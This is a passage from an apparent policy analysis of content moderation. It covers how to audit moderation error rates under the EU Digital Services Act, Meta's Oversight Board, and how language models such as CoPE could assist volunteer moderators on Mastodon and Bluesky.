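The margin of error covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the judges. If the judges' majority verdict were wrong on 5% of the correct removals and 5% of the wrongful ones, a measured wrongful-removal rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 5.6%. The auditor should therefore publish how often the judges disagreed.

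To find violations that the moderator missed, an auditor has to sample posts that stayed up. If one in 200 of those posts breaks a rule, a random sample of 400 will contain only about two violations. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) suggest using a classifier to sort the posts by how likely they are to break the rules. The auditor checks a larger share of the suspicious posts, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. In simulations, this method efficiently estimated recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator caught.

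### What reversals can prove without a sample

Successful appeals don't show how many removals were wrong, but they can set a minimum. Suppose a platform promises in advance that no more than a share *b* of its removals will be wrong. It then makes *D* removals and reverses *R* of them on appeal. Agarwal and colleagues show that it has missed its target if

(1 − *ε*)*R*/*D* > *b*,

where *ε* is the share of reversals that didn't correct a real mistake, such as posts restored as a goodwill gesture. In their example, the target allows 3% of removals to be wrong, and the platform reverses 47,000 out of 1 million, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were unjustified.

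The people who appeal need not be representative, because appeals from more people could only raise the minimum. But the check works in only one direction, since a low number of reversals may just mean that the platform refuses most appeals. The reversals must also come from the same removals that the platform counts in *D*.

The check needs a target that the platform set beforehand, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to set one. Agarwal and colleagues concede that a platform required to set a target could choose a very easy one. They suggest requiring platforms to publish the target they use internally and explain any change to it.

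### What European law brings out

The Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest must break these figures down by official EU language and report twice a year. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced the first reports in a common, machine-readable format, which were due at the end of February. Platforms use the template to report accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how they measured them. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, comes with separate data files on appeals, automated tools and staff.

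Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The table shows five of them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook could report 100% accuracy while missing nearly half of all violations because most posts break no rules, and leaving them up counts as a correct decision. Wei and colleagues had warned about this problem before the reports existed, and argued for using precision and recall instead. YouTube probably counts recall in an unusual way, since it reported almost 100% for advertisements.

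Outsiders can't easily compare these figures, because the law doesn't define what counts as a correct decision. A platform may have people re-examine a sample, or count as correct every removal it didn't reverse on appeal. Under the second definition, refusing more appeals would raise its reported accuracy. Meta's global estimate of Instagram's precision for part of the same period was lower, at just over 87%, and the published figures don't show whether the difference comes from the region, the mix of removals or the definition.

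The language breakdowns were also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, so their figures don't separate French speakers from Dutch speakers in Belgium. Pinterest provided no breakdown.

The common format lets anyone compare the reports with the Transparency Database. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, Facebook's two totals were close, at 172 million and 184 million. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content but filed only about 170,000 in the database, and X reported 21 million and filed none. The database can also be used to check company statements. Platforms had described special measures for the 2024 European elections, but Tessa and colleagues found that the moderation recorded in the database stayed largely stable.

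Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor with access to a company's systems could read its prompts and run the sampling exercise described above, but the public sees only the published report, if there is one. KPMG (2026) had to leave the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX out of its comparison of audit reports because neither had published one by December 2025.

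Researchers can apply for internal data if they study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. They must disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from Croatia's regulator, HAKOM. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request. Tech Policy Press calculates that the whole process can take up to 175 working days, or almost nine months.

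The process for giving vetted researchers access to data opened in October 2025, and had drawn 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access. That was still within the time limit, but no vetted study could yet have examined Meta's move to language models.

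| What outsiders need | What European law provides |
|---|---|
| The policy the model receives | Public terms and a description of the tools, but not the prompt |
| Dated versions of the model and prompt | Notice of significant changes to the terms only |
| Error rates by rule and language | The platforms' own figures, overall and by language |
| Reversal rates | Complaint outcomes, which may not match the removals in the same report |
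| An independently judged random sample | Possible through audits or vetted research, but not a standard part of the reports |

### The Oversight Board's research

When Meta announced its new systems in March 2026, the co-chairs of its Oversight Board asked for more than the law requires. Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They wanted the public to see how the models perform in different cultures and in conflict zones. They also called for regular audits of the models' actual performance and offered to assess the systems independently.

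The Oversight Board has since had early, confidential access to Meta's system. It disclosed this on 1 October in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which announces a research project to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, what users should be told, and how to test and audit such systems. CyberWell wrote its comment in response. The Board had not published its report by early December 2026.

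Confidential access lets the Board see things that outside experiments can't reveal, but readers will have to trust its account unless the report includes figures they can check. The Board's earlier *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that leading models, including Meta's, were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. That finding is easier to check because anyone can send a public chatbot the same questions.

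### Privacy, trade secrets and funding

Privacy is a good reason not to publish the sampled posts. They may come from private accounts, describe somebody's illness or contain illegal images. The Transparency Database avoids this problem by leaving posts out, but that means nobody can use it to judge whether a removal was right. A platform could show the posts only to auditors and vetted researchers under secure conditions, and publish the totals. It would have to merge very small groups, because a figure for three removals in one language might identify the people involved.

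Companies may also regard their prompts as trade secrets. Like the risk of evasion, this is a better reason to hide the signals that expose fraud than to hide the rules and exceptions. A platform could keep the sensitive parts private and still publish a digital fingerprint of the whole prompt, a short code that changes whenever the text does. An auditor could later use this to confirm that the prompt the company hands over is the one it used on a given day. The platform may not know what instructions its supplier has added, but it can at least name the model and version.

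Funding is a problem for both kinds of overseer. Platforms pay their own auditors, and Meta pays for the Oversight Board. *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation* (Reuters, 2024) describes the Board as operating independently. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) calls the Board "Meta-funded" when introducing its chatbot study. That study criticised a Meta model along with its competitors', so the funding doesn't prevent unfavourable findings. But it may influence which questions the Board asks, and Meta can decide how much of its system the Board sees.

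An overseer's findings deserve more trust if others can repeat the work. Agarwal and colleagues argue that outsiders should fix the sample size, categories and counting rules before anyone looks at the data, because a company can otherwise hide problems by choosing a smaller sample. If the Board, a paid auditor and a university team each drew their own sample of 400 removals under the same rules, any large disagreement between their findings would be visible, whoever had paid for the work.

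## What would language models change on federated networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky?

A federated network consists of separately run servers that exchange posts. There can be thousands of them, each with its own rules and moderators, so outside auditors can't examine a single company's moderation as they can with Meta or TikTok. Most of the moderators are unpaid, and many work alone. Language models could take over some of their work, since several capable models now run on a single graphics card. But the worst gaps in due process come from the way servers share information. When one server hides a post written on another, the author usually gets no notice and has no formal way to appeal, whether a person or a model made the decision.

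### One report on two Mastodon servers

Mastodon is free software that lets anyone run a small social network on their own server. Servers exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub, which also connects them to servers running other software, such as PeerTube for videos. Users call the whole network the fediverse.

Suppose the person who wrote the post about the man on the bus uses Northside, an invented server whose rules allow people to quote a slur to condemn it. One of their followers uses Lakeside, another invented server, which bans slurs in every context. The follower reports the post to Lakeside's moderators and has the report forwarded to Northside. Northside's moderators can read the report but can't see who sent it, according to Fedi.Tips' *Reporting problematic content or nasty behaviour to moderators on the Fediverse*.

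Moderation on Mastodon is always local, so each team decides only for its own server (*Moderation actions*, Mastodon documentation). Lakeside can limit the author's account, which makes it less visible there, or suspend it, but the post stays up on Northside. Hachyderm (2024), a volunteer-run Mastodon server, points out that servers don't share their reports or decisions, so neither team learns what the other did.

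| | Northside (the author's server) | Lakeside (the follower's server) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on quoted slurs | Allowed | Banned |
| Decision | Leave the post up | Suspend the author's account on Lakeside |
| Does the author get a notice? | No action to report | No |
| Does the follower learn the outcome? | No | Not from the software |
| Can the author appeal? | Nothing to appeal | Not through the software |

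According to Hachyderm, Mastodon notifies users only when their own server acts on their account, and it doesn't tell them what happened to reports they filed. The author could write to Lakeside's moderators, but would first have to notice that the followers there had stopped responding.

Procedures vary between servers even when they moderate their own users. On mastodon.social, one of the servers covered by Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, users receive a notice of what the moderators did, which may include an explanation. Hachyderm publishes an appeals process. Infosec.exchange, a server for security professionals, warns that a ban "may be permanent and without warning", and its rules include "Don't be a jerk." European law requires small services to give reasons for their decisions but not to offer appeals.

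### Defederation and shared blocklists

If Lakeside's moderators decide that Northside as a whole is the problem, they can defederate from it, and the two servers stop exchanging posts. This cuts every connection between their users, including users who never broke a rule. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) classes defederation as a group-level sanction. In 2022, Columbia Journalism Review reported that other servers were blocking a server that the podcaster Adam Davidson had set up for journalists. The block applied to all its members, whatever they had posted.

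Users have some remedies. Mastodon's "Severed relationships" page lets them download a list of the follows and followers they lost to each server block, according to Fedi.Tips. The author of the bus post could also move to a server that Lakeside accepts. Many servers publish the names of the servers they block, but some hide the list for safety reasons, according to Fedi.Tips' *Blocking and Muting Servers on Mastodon*. People who move keep their follows and followers but lose their old posts, as the newsletter Fediverse Report explained when users were leaving the Fosstodon server.

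Many servers also copy others' decisions about whom to block. The nonprofit Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS) supports volunteer moderators and surveys them every year. In its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), 58% of services used shared blocklists, up from 50% a year earlier. IFTAS (2026) publishes some blocklists based on 51%, 66% or 80% agreement among the servers whose blocks it tracks, and others that people have reviewed.

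Servers may agree on which servers to block partly because they copy each other's blocks. Suppose 51 of 100 servers review a server called Northside and block it, and 30 of the others automatically import the list of servers blocked by at least 51%. If the count includes the importers, 81 servers now block Northside, and it moves onto the 80% list although nobody has reviewed it again. One mistake can therefore spread to many servers without any AI. IFTAS expects communities to move towards connecting with new servers only after approving them. That would prevent some abuse, but it would also isolate new servers until others approved them.

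### How Bluesky divides the work

On Bluesky, users' posts are stored on personal data servers that anyone can run, but one company, also called Bluesky, moderates for every new user by default. Its moderation service can take a post down or attach a label such as "rude" or "threat". The app hides a labelled post, covers it with a warning or shows it, depending on the label and the reader's settings.

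Since March 2024, anyone on Bluesky has been able to run a labeler, a service that attaches its own labels to posts. There were 62 by that May, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). If the people on Lakeside ran a labeler that marked every slur, subscribers could hide the bus post while everyone else still saw it. This avoids much of the damage of defederation, because readers who dislike one post don't have to cut off a whole community.

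However, independent labelers have limited influence. Users have to find them and subscribe, and a labeler can't restore a post the company has taken down. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) also describes five labelers that the company runs to comply with national laws in Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. These apply automatically to people connecting from those countries, and users can't change the labelers' settings. Three of the five had issued labels, 115 in all.

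Bluesky (2026) reports 41.4 million users at the end of 2025, including those on independent data servers. During the year, 1.24 million people filed 9.97 million reports. The company applied 16.49 million labels, about 95% of them automatically, and took down 2.45 million accounts and items of content. More than 267,000 users appealed at least once. A person reviews every appeal, but users whose posts are removed have to appeal by email. The company doesn't state how many appeals succeed in its account of the process.

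The label "sexual-figurative" gives a rough idea of how long corrections take on Bluesky. The platform's software sometimes mistakes figurative art for pornography, and moderators have mostly used this label to correct the mistake on appeal. Singh and colleagues found that a typical post received the label 10.8 days after publication, and that a quarter took more than 43 days. The appeals themselves may have been quicker, because some artists probably didn't notice the mistake at once.

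Judgments that Bluesky leaves to people are also slow. The same audit found that the median time to label a post was 5.5 seconds for "porn", but 8.4 days for "rude", 10.8 days for "threat" and 13 days for "intolerant". The researchers judged 27 posts harmful in a random sample of 1,000. Bluesky had labelled six of them, all automatically, and none of the 17 left to human moderators. This gives a recall of 22%, compared with 12% in Majumdar and colleagues' equally small sample.

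### Who does the work, and who helps them?

IFTAS surveyed 184 services with about 7 million accounts, roughly 42% of all known accounts on ActivityPub. They had 290 moderators, or one for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 a year earlier. The change could come from moderators leaving, from growth, or from a different mix of services answering the survey. Only 17% of the services had moderation around the clock. Those that disclosed their finances raised $13,933 a month in total and had fixed costs of $21,402.

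In IFTAS's *Behind the Numbers*, only 13% of respondents called moderation their main focus, and one in five said it had harmed their mental health. One wrote, "There is no backup. If I disappear for a week, everything piles up."

Bluesky had about 100 moderators in 2024, according to All Global News' *Bluesky Moderation Reports Surge in 2024*. It had 25.9 million users at the time, so there was roughly one moderator for every 260,000 accounts. In the IFTAS survey, the ratio was one for every 24,288 accounts, counting inactive ones. These ratios are a poor measure of who is more overworked, because Bluesky's staff have automated systems and a volunteer may have only an hour in the evening.

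Support for volunteers has shrunk. In March 2025, IFTAS (2025) ended its scanning service, its FediCheck tool, its protection for moderators at risk of harassment and its Bluesky labeler. According to Fediverse Report, the scanning service had found and reported child sexual abuse material for other servers, and FediCheck had distributed shared blocklists. IFTAS had planned a $1.2 million budget that included scanning, but had no committed money to sustain its services (*Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*). By January 2026 it had one full-time worker, who was unpaid. In July it announced that it would close its website for checking servers' reputations and offer downloadable lists instead.

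ROOST, another nonprofit, gives away software for others to run. Its Coop program organises reports into queues and handles appeals, and its Osprey program applies automatic rules to signs of abuse, such as spam patterns. Bluesky uses both. ROOST says that Osprey processes more than 45 million events a day there and that its first set of automated rules triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. *T&S Across the Fediverse* (Blaede, 2026) reports that several fediverse platforms plan to adopt ROOST's tools. A volunteer still has to install such a program and make the decisions, so developers are also working on shared providers that many small servers could use.

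### What could a model do for a volunteer?

Most of the published evidence comes from tests on collected posts, not from servers that have put a language model in charge of live reports. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three downloadable models, each small enough to run on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and four commercial ones. The tests used English-language Bluesky posts and Bluesky's one-sentence definitions of "rude", "intolerant" and "threat".

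The downloadable models did about as well as the commercial ones. On posts where Bluesky and the human annotators agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts and correctly passed 91% to 96% of the others. These were the clearer cases, and the sample contained far more rude posts than an ordinary feed. A model's usefulness depends on which posts it reads. The table is for a model assumed to catch 95% of rude posts and pass 95% of the others.

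| | 200 reported posts, half of them rude | 10,000 ordinary posts, 1% of them rude |
|---|---|---|
| Rude posts flagged | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 5 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 16% |

A volunteer who used the model to sort reports would get mostly sound advice. If the same model screened every post, the volunteer would have to clear nearly 500 innocent ones. Reported posts are probably harder to judge than random ones, so the 95% in the first column is probably too high, but the difference between the columns would remain large.

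The models made different mistakes with threats and intolerance. They almost never flagged an innocent post, but most missed substantially more violations. This makes them suitable for moving urgent reports to the front of a queue, since a real threat might otherwise wait for days. They are not suitable for closing reports automatically, because no person would see the threats they missed.

Federated servers also need a model that can apply many different rules. Training a separate classifier for each server doesn't work well, since a small community has few labelled examples. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025), classifiers trained separately on individual Mastodon servers' posts had an average F1 score of only 0.63 for harmful content. A server can instead give its rules to a language model. Chou and colleagues summarise an experiment in which La Cava and Tagarelli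 collected the rules of 508 Mastodon servers and 100 posts from each. Six small downloadable models graded how well the posts complied, explained their grades and suggested improvements, with positive results. This experiment comes closest to testing moderation by local rules, but grading posts is easier than deciding how to handle an angry complaint.

A model could also help a moderator who can't read a reported post by translating it and the surrounding conversation. Translation can lose the meaning of a local insult, so the moderator should treat it as provisional and ask a speaker of the language before suspending anyone. A model could translate the decision for the author too, which a volunteer working alone would rarely have time to do.

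When IFTAS asked volunteers which tools they needed most, they ranked spam detection first, detection of child sexual abuse material second and hate speech detection fourth. A language model given a written policy may recognise a scam, but it cannot replace the specialised scanning, legal advice and reporting that abuse material requires. Large-scale spam is often easier to stop by analysing how accounts behave than by analysing the text of each post.

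### CoPE

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE to apply many policies cheaply. The model has 9 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. It takes a written policy and a text, and outputs 0 or 1.

A model that learns from one policy can score well by recognising what hate speech usually looks like, without reading the policy. To prevent this, the team trained CoPE on the same texts under policies that contradicted each other. A subtle insult might break a rule against slights towards many groups but be allowed under a rule that banned only violent threats against a few, so the model could get both answers right only by reading the policy. The team started with a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, then wrote four stricter or looser versions of each. For some kinds of harm, they also removed individual definitions, which produced up to 25 policies for a single kind.

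Each policy had to be clear enough that a text had a correct label under it. The team therefore had a language model reword each policy, used a tool based on GPT-4 to label texts under both wordings, and examined the texts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched closely. The table shows CoPE's results on texts and policies that were not in its training data.

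| Type of content | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (another team's test set) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

These are strong results for a small model, but they look better than what a volunteer should expect. The team's company, Zentropi, makes CoPE, and its own labelling process produced most of the answers counted as correct. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o. All the tests were in English. Almost a third of CoPE's harassment flags were wrong, and harassment is one of the most common complaints on a social network. Bluesky received nearly 2 million reports of it in 2025.

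The paper says that CoPE runs on one consumer-grade graphics card, but its example, Nvidia's L40S, is made for data centres. The claim is still plausible, because CoPE's 9 billion parameters take up 18 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on the 24-gigabyte card that Chou and colleagues used. A bigger problem for due process is that CoPE gives no reasons. If a server used another model to write the notice, the explanation would only be a guess at why CoPE answered 1.

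### A labeler built on a prompt

Somebody could connect a model like CoPE to Bluesky's public stream of posts, give it one community's rule, and publish its answers as labels. The service could label posts in seconds instead of days and show subscribers the exact rule. Checking every post would be expensive, because Bluesky's users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, or about 45 a second, and CoPE needs up to a fifth of a second per text on a powerful data-centre processor. At that speed, one processor taking posts one at a time could keep up with about a ninth of them. A volunteer could check fewer posts, for example only replies to subscribers.

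Readers choose a labeler, but it can also label authors who never agreed to its rules. If the Lakeside labeler marked the bus post as hate speech, its subscribers might think badly of the author. The label "contains a slur" would be less damaging and easier to defend, because it describes the post without judging the author's motive. The operator should also provide a way to object, and somebody has to answer the objections. IFTAS had to close its own Bluesky labeler for lack of resources, and cheaper labelling wouldn't have paid for someone to answer objections.

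### Where the posts go

A server that rents a language model from another company sends that company its users' posts. This matters less for public posts on Bluesky, which anyone can collect. Bluesky also already sends every uploaded image and video to the outside firm Hive for checking. On Mastodon, a report from a user can include a direct message or a followers-only post, whose author may have chosen a small server to avoid large technology companies.

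Some communities also have reasons to distrust automation. At a conference that Blaede attended, Evan Prodromou, a co-author of ActivityPub, said that automated systems on other platforms had worked against LGBTQ people and political dissidents, and that this is why the fediverse moderates by hand. Prodromou was still hopeful about tools that communities build around their own values.

The model's supplier can also interfere with moderation. In the threats part of Chou and colleagues' test, Microsoft's content filter blocked 324 posts before they reached GPT-4o. The team counted each blocked post as a violation, which was sensible for the experiment. On a live server, this would mean that Microsoft's filter determined the outcome instead of the server's rule.

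Running a model locally avoids both problems. But 47% of the services in the IFTAS survey host fewer than 100 accounts, and few of their owners will buy and maintain a graphics card to judge a handful of reports a month. They are more likely to share a provider, which would then see reports from many communities. Owners could limit the risk by sending only public posts, removing names, and having a person read private messages.

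### One model on many servers

IFTAS warns of "commercial capture", in which a few companies' moderation services become the only practical way to handle the volume. Suppose 50 servers carry the bus post, and the moderators on each have a 10% chance of wrongly hiding it. If they decide independently, about five servers will hide it, and the chance that all 50 do is practically zero. If all 50 use one model with the same instruction, and the model has a 10% chance of misclassifying this kind of post, there is a 10% chance that all 50 hide it and a 90% chance that none do.

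The average number of servers hiding the post is five in both cases, so both would score the same on an accuracy test. But being hidden everywhere is much worse for the author. Moving to another server, the main protection a federated network offers, also does not help if the new server uses the same model in the same way.

Local rules reduce this risk only if the model follows them, including the exceptions. Shared providers could reduce it further by offering a choice of models, and server administrators could compare the models on a common set of posts before adopting one.

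### Would moderators forget how to moderate?

Neumann and colleagues worry that language models could gradually weaken a community's ability to govern itself. In a self-governing community, volunteers write guidelines, argue about difficult cases and revise the guidelines in response. They learn what a rule does in practice by dealing with cases. If a model takes over the cases, they lose that experience and become worse at noticing when a rule needs to change. They may also reword their rules to suit the model, until the community's norms are limited to what the current model can apply. The model may also be slow to recognise new meanings because it learned from past writing.

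The argument rests on reasoning and earlier research, not on a study of communities before and after they adopted a model. Infosec.exchange, for example, can enforce "Don't be a jerk" because its moderators know the community. CoPE's developers deliberately avoided criteria that depend on an author's intentions, so a server that wanted to use CoPE would have to turn the rule into a list of forbidden behaviour. Newcomers would learn more from the list than from the original rule, but it would not cover new ways of being a jerk.

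Defenders of policy prompts can reply that much local knowledge is already easily lost. In IFTAS's survey, more than 40% of respondents who worked with other moderators had no formal guidance for their team. When an exhausted volunteer leaves such a team, the team loses what that person knew. Writing a policy clear enough for a model could preserve some of that knowledge and expose disagreements that the team had never discussed.

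Advisory use answers the objection better, and Neumann and colleagues recommend it. As with appeals, a moderator could decide each case before seeing the model's decision, and the team could then discuss the cases where the two decisions differed. That saves less time than letting the model decide. One compromise is to automate obvious spam but have people judge all account suspensions and a random tenth of the other cases without the model. The sample would keep the moderators in practice and show how often the model is wrong on that server.

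### Like treatment, reasons and appeal

Language models could help most with treating similar posts alike. A Mastodon server with several volunteer moderators could use a model to apply the same written rule whoever was on duty. On Bluesky, moderators mostly judge posts that somebody has reported, so of two equally rude posts, only the reported one may get a label. A model that read both would treat them more alike, though it would also wrongly flag posts that nobody had minded.

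Bluesky has given users better reasons for its decisions since November 2025, when it began to include in its notices the policy that the user broke, how serious the violation was and how many violations the user has. But the company's description of the system is inconsistent. In one passage, a critical violation leads to permanent removal on the first offence, and in another, the system allows up to four. A model can't explain that rule correctly until the company decides what it is. The public record of labels shows which post got which label and when, but not why, so outsiders can measure the service as Singh and colleagues did but can't check its reasons.

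On Mastodon, a model could draft a specific notice for a volunteer in seconds, but the software has no way to deliver it to an author on another server. Developers would have to add a message between servers containing the action taken, the rule applied, whether software made the decision and how to object. A model could then translate it. Servers should be able to withhold such notices, because telling a server full of harassers who blocked them and why could prompt more abuse.

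Appeals need a similar connection. For example, Northside's moderators could forward the author's objection to Lakeside with the last sentence of the bus post highlighted. Lakeside's moderators would still decide, and their rule would allow them to refuse. Ozone, a moderation tool for Bluesky's protocol, has recorded each report's path from arrival to decision since May 2026, according to AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026). Such a log would help reviewers see what happened when they consider an appeal, but it doesn't oblige an independent labeler to hear one.

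### Are different outcomes unfair?

Northside and Lakeside treated the same post differently because they have different rules. *Labour pains* (2025), based on interviews with staff of seven Mastodon servers and an IFTAS representative, found that servers tend to adopt measures that fit their own communities. Each moderator should treat like cases alike under its own rules, but this doesn't require every community to adopt the same rules. A difference in treatment can therefore be legitimate if it comes from different rules rather than from a moderator applying its own rules inconsistently.

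| | Both servers have the same rule | Their rules require different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Like cases treated alike | One server isn't enforcing its own rule |
| Different verdicts | Arbitrary | Self-government |

Language models can cause servers with identical rules to make different decisions only because they rent different models, a difference no community chose. They can also lead servers with opposite rules to the same decision, if the servers share a model that ignores an exception in one set of rules. Server operators could check for both problems by running the same few hundred posts through each system and seeing whether the rules explain where the decisions differ.

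Self-government is also a weaker defence when leaving is difficult. The person who wrote the bus post can put up with Lakeside's rule because Northside and other servers remain open. If most servers import the same blocklist or use the same model, that person has nowhere comparable to go. On Bluesky, people can choose among labelers, but a takedown by the company affects nearly everyone who uses its app. The company therefore owes its users stronger procedures than a server for 50 friends owes its members.

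Defederation is the hardest case to defend, because Northside's members didn't choose Lakeside's rules and most of them broke none. Lakeside may still have good reason to do it if Northside's moderators ignore serious abuse and Lakeside's few volunteers can't block the abusers one by one. A model could help them find out whether that is so by checking 200 recent posts that Northside sent to Lakeside, and a moderator could read the flagged posts and some of the others. If three accounts were responsible for the abuse, Lakeside could suspend those three and leave everybody else connected.
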